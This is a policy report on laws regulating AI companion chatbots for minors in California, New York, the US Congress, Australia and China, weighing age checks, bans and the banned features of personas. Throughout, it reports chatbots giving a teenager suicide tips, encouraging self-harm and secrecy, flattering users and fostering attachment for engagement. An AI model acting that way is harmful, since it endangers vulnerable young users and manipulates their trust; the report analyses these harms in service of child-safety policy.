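| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed on 28 October; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Passed committee on 30 April; not law |

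SB 243 has large gaps. Its reminder comes "at least every three hours" of continuing conversation, so the girl with the ten-minute habit will never receive one. Its rule on sexual content covers explicit images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, so it may not cover a written sexual role play between a persona and a teenager's character. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

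Its duties towards minors also apply only if the company "knows" that the user is a minor, so a company that never asks has fewer duties than one that checks. New York has reversed this incentive by letting a company offer the 12 features only to users whose age it has checked. A user's own word counts only if she says she is a minor. The company must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the data immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep them.

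Under New York's rule, a "covered minor" is a user the company actually knows is a minor. If a reasonable check mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult, the company can lawfully give her every feature banned for minors. An adult who refuses all the checks will get none of those features.

New York already had a milder law. Since 5 November 2025, it has required operators of AI companions to maintain crisis protocols, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

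California has since added a stronger law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law limits how long minors can use companion chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must also assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. OpenAI supported the bill, and the state senate had passed an earlier version 39–0.

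The audits could provide evidence of whether a safeguard works, which eSafety could not get from the four companion companies. The duty to alert parents is riskier, because a parent may be the source of the danger.

Another of California's new laws puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon.

Federal law is less settled. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that in August a Senate committee advanced four other bills on addictive design and chatbots, which conflict with a package the House had already passed. The GUARD Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

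Australia's rules focus on the content companion apps can produce rather than the relationships users form with them. Since March 2026, its industry codes on age-restricted material have required companion services that can produce sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages before giving access to it. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. The requirement doesn't apply to a companion that can't produce such material, even if it tells a child that it loves her.

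In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would have required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an AI for emotional companionship. The draft would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

### How a definition decides what the law covers

SB 243 exempts a video game character that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Whether a character qualifies therefore depends partly on how well the game's filter works. Suppose a language model generates the lines of an innkeeper in a fantasy game. If a player says he wants to die and the innkeeper replies with a few sympathetic words, the character can evidently discuss self-harm, and the developer may lose the exemption.

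New York's law has no exemption for games. Marta converses in ordinary language and adapts to the player, so the law covers her. One of the 12 features is any output suggesting that the AI is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. If Marta complains to a 14-year-old that her feet hurt, her developer may be breaking the law. An innkeeper who picks from 50 prewritten lines could legally make the same complaint, because that character does not run on generative AI.

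General assistants matter far more, since most young people who confide in an AI use one of them. SB 243 covers any chatbot that is "capable of" meeting social needs, whatever its maker designed it for, and CalMatters (2025) gave ChatGPT as an example of a product the law covers. New York's 2025 law has a slightly narrower definition, which refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and send unsolicited prompts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The maker of an assistant with no memory could argue that the 2025 law does not apply. That argument would be hard to make under S 9051-B because its definition does not mention memory.

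According to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, the GUARD Act would restrict chatbots "designed to" show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. A company could argue that it designed its assistant for homework and spreadsheets. A court would then have to decide whether a product's purpose is what the company intended or what teenagers do with it. Definitions of companions differed in much the same way between the surveys that found 8% and 72% of young people using them.

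McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to have safety rules written so that some of their key products are exempt. Their complaints that the rules are too broad have some basis, though. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected that an early version of New York's bill could cover customer-service chatbots, and the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* raised the same objection about tutoring and homework tools.

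The final text exempts tools for customer service, research and technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A maths tutor built on a general language model will usually also answer a message about an angry father, so it may fall outside the exemption. Even then, it can still teach minors as long as it has none of the 12 features.

### What New York's list does to a persona

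Half of the 12 features are things that most people would call misconduct. They include promoting self-harm, encouraging secrecy, producing sexually explicit content and putting engagement ahead of safety. Others are what makes a persona a persona. Besides banning outputs that suggest a human or living character, the law bans:

- claims of a personal or professional relationship with the user
- personal opinions and emotional appeals
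- flattery
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response
- the use of personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before.

The vampire would break the rule on characters with his first sentence because he has human emotions, whether or not he legally counts as alive. The suspects in the boy's detective story would break it too. For users known to be minors, the law therefore comes close to removing personas altogether, including those in harmless fiction. LaCasse quotes Governor Kathy Hochul presenting the law as an end to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", but its text covers much more than those roles.

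An assistant could also break the law through ordinary friendliness. Suppose a homework chatbot writes, "As your tutor, I think this draft is much stronger. How are you feeling about the exam?" A strict reader could find a professional relationship, a personal opinion, flattery and an unprompted question about emotions, although most parents would consider this decent tutoring. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

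The attorney general can issue regulations that clarify the boundary. Until then, a cautious company will probably stay well away from it, because the penalties could be large. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted one for each of 1,000 affected minors, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, and counting each message would make it far higher.

The rule on old information would weaken attachment, since a persona that cannot bring up last week's exam has less chance to seem devoted. It would also give companies less reason to store children's secrets. But it could cause a chatbot to miss warning signs. If a girl mentions on Monday evening that she has hurt herself, a chatbot that cannot use this on Tuesday evening may treat "I can't face tomorrow" as a complaint about school. The attorney general could solve this by allowing older information for safety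 checks only.

### The case for keeping minors out

Supporters of bans argue that milder measures are unreliable. Filters miss indirect and gradual harm, reminders repeat what users already know, and the strongest attachment may grow out of messages that no filter would flag. An age check also has to be right only once per user, while a filter has to be right across thousands of replies. Even with a perfect filter, a child would still have a companion that can keep talking to her indefinitely, owned by a company with an interest in keeping her on the app.

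In a New York State Senate press release, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*, Steyer argued that "no one under 18 should use unsafe AI companion chatbots". The word "unsafe" leaves room for companions shown to be safe. He also said there that three in four teenagers use AI companions. That figure resembles Common Sense Media's own 72%, which includes personal use of assistants, so it greatly overstates how many teenagers a ban on companion apps would affect.

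The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, reported that more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York had endorsed S 9051. Their support shows that concern extends beyond politicians, but it is not evidence that the law will work.

A conditional ban becomes a full ban if no product can meet its conditions. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence or sexual exchanges. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that its broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using these products at all. The objection has a technical basis, since a language model picks its words partly by chance, and every chatbot in Mock and colleagues' tests failed some scenarios. If any foreseeable failure is enough to disqualify a companion, no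 current one would be allowed. A legislature that wants to reward safer products would need to set a maximum failure rate and a standard test.

### The case against

Bans would take companions away from young people who use them without trouble. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. No trial described in this report has tested a companion as a therapist for minors, and a tutor does not need to be a companion. The loss is clearer for a teenager who has nobody else to ask about being gay, or who enjoys writing stories with a character.

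Age checks would also burden adults, because a service has to check everyone to keep minors out. ITIF's later report, Ambrose (2026), *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, instead proposes a "child flag" that wouldn't require adults to prove their age. A parent would mark a child's device once, and apps would have to look for the mark and block age-restricted content.

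The child flag treats every unmarked user as an adult, so children are left unprotected if their parents never set it or if they use somebody else's phone. New York's law instead withholds the risky features until a user's age has been checked, so adults who want privacy must either give some of it up or go without those features.

Ambrose also wants parents to make more of the decisions. She opposes legal time limits but favours controls that let parents set their own. She praises the parental controls in the CHATBOT Act, a bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let parents limit time and switch off rewards and notifications. Newsom gave the usual reply when he signed California's laws, saying that "parents can't compete" with the engineering or the algorithms. Switching off rewards by default for every minor would meet both concerns better than a setting that parents have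 to find.

The two camps agree on some points despite their slogans. Ambrose accepts that there is a "clear need" for regulation after recent suicides, and she recommends rules for conversations about suicide and for the misuse of characters popular with children. Kentucky's complaint describes chatbots based on such characters, from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. She also advises against relying on warning labels, which fits the evidence on reminders. Her advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is harder to accept, because users in Chen and Hiniker's interviews readily trusted a companion that always took their side.

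Free expression is the main legal objection. Civil liberties and privacy groups have criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's words. In Megan Garcia's case, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the case settled before a higher court could rule.

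A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The ruling supports age checks for erotic personas much more than it supports a law that would stop a 16-year-old from discussing poetry with a simulated poet, because that conversation contains nothing that is unlawful to show to a minor.

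### Where banned users go

A ban protects a teenager only if what she does next is safer. Suppose that a share *s* of the minors on a banned app move to something else, and that the risk of serious harm there is *k* times as high as before. The total harm, compared with the harm before the ban, is then

*s* × *k*.

A ban reduces harm if the share of users who move to another app, multiplied by the ratio of the new risk to the old, is less than 1. If 30% of users move and the new risk is twice the old one, harm falls to 60% of its former level. If the new risk is four times the old one, harm rises to 120%, even though most users have stopped. A teenager who stays on the same app with a false birth date also counts as having moved, because she now has adult settings.

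Nobody has measured *s* or *k* for Character.AI's closure, but the tests by Wei and colleagues give some idea of *k*. Character.AI had one of the lowest rates of unsafe answers among the 16 character platforms, so a minor who moved to another of these platforms would probably get more unsafe answers. General-purpose models gave far fewer unsafe answers, so moving to an assistant may well be an improvement, particularly if the minor uses a version with limits for teenagers.

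This gives some support to New York's decision to regulate assistants and companion apps together. But the rules have to leave assistants good enough that a worried 15-year-old will keep using them. Otherwise, she may look for a character site that ignores the law or a model that runs on her own computer.
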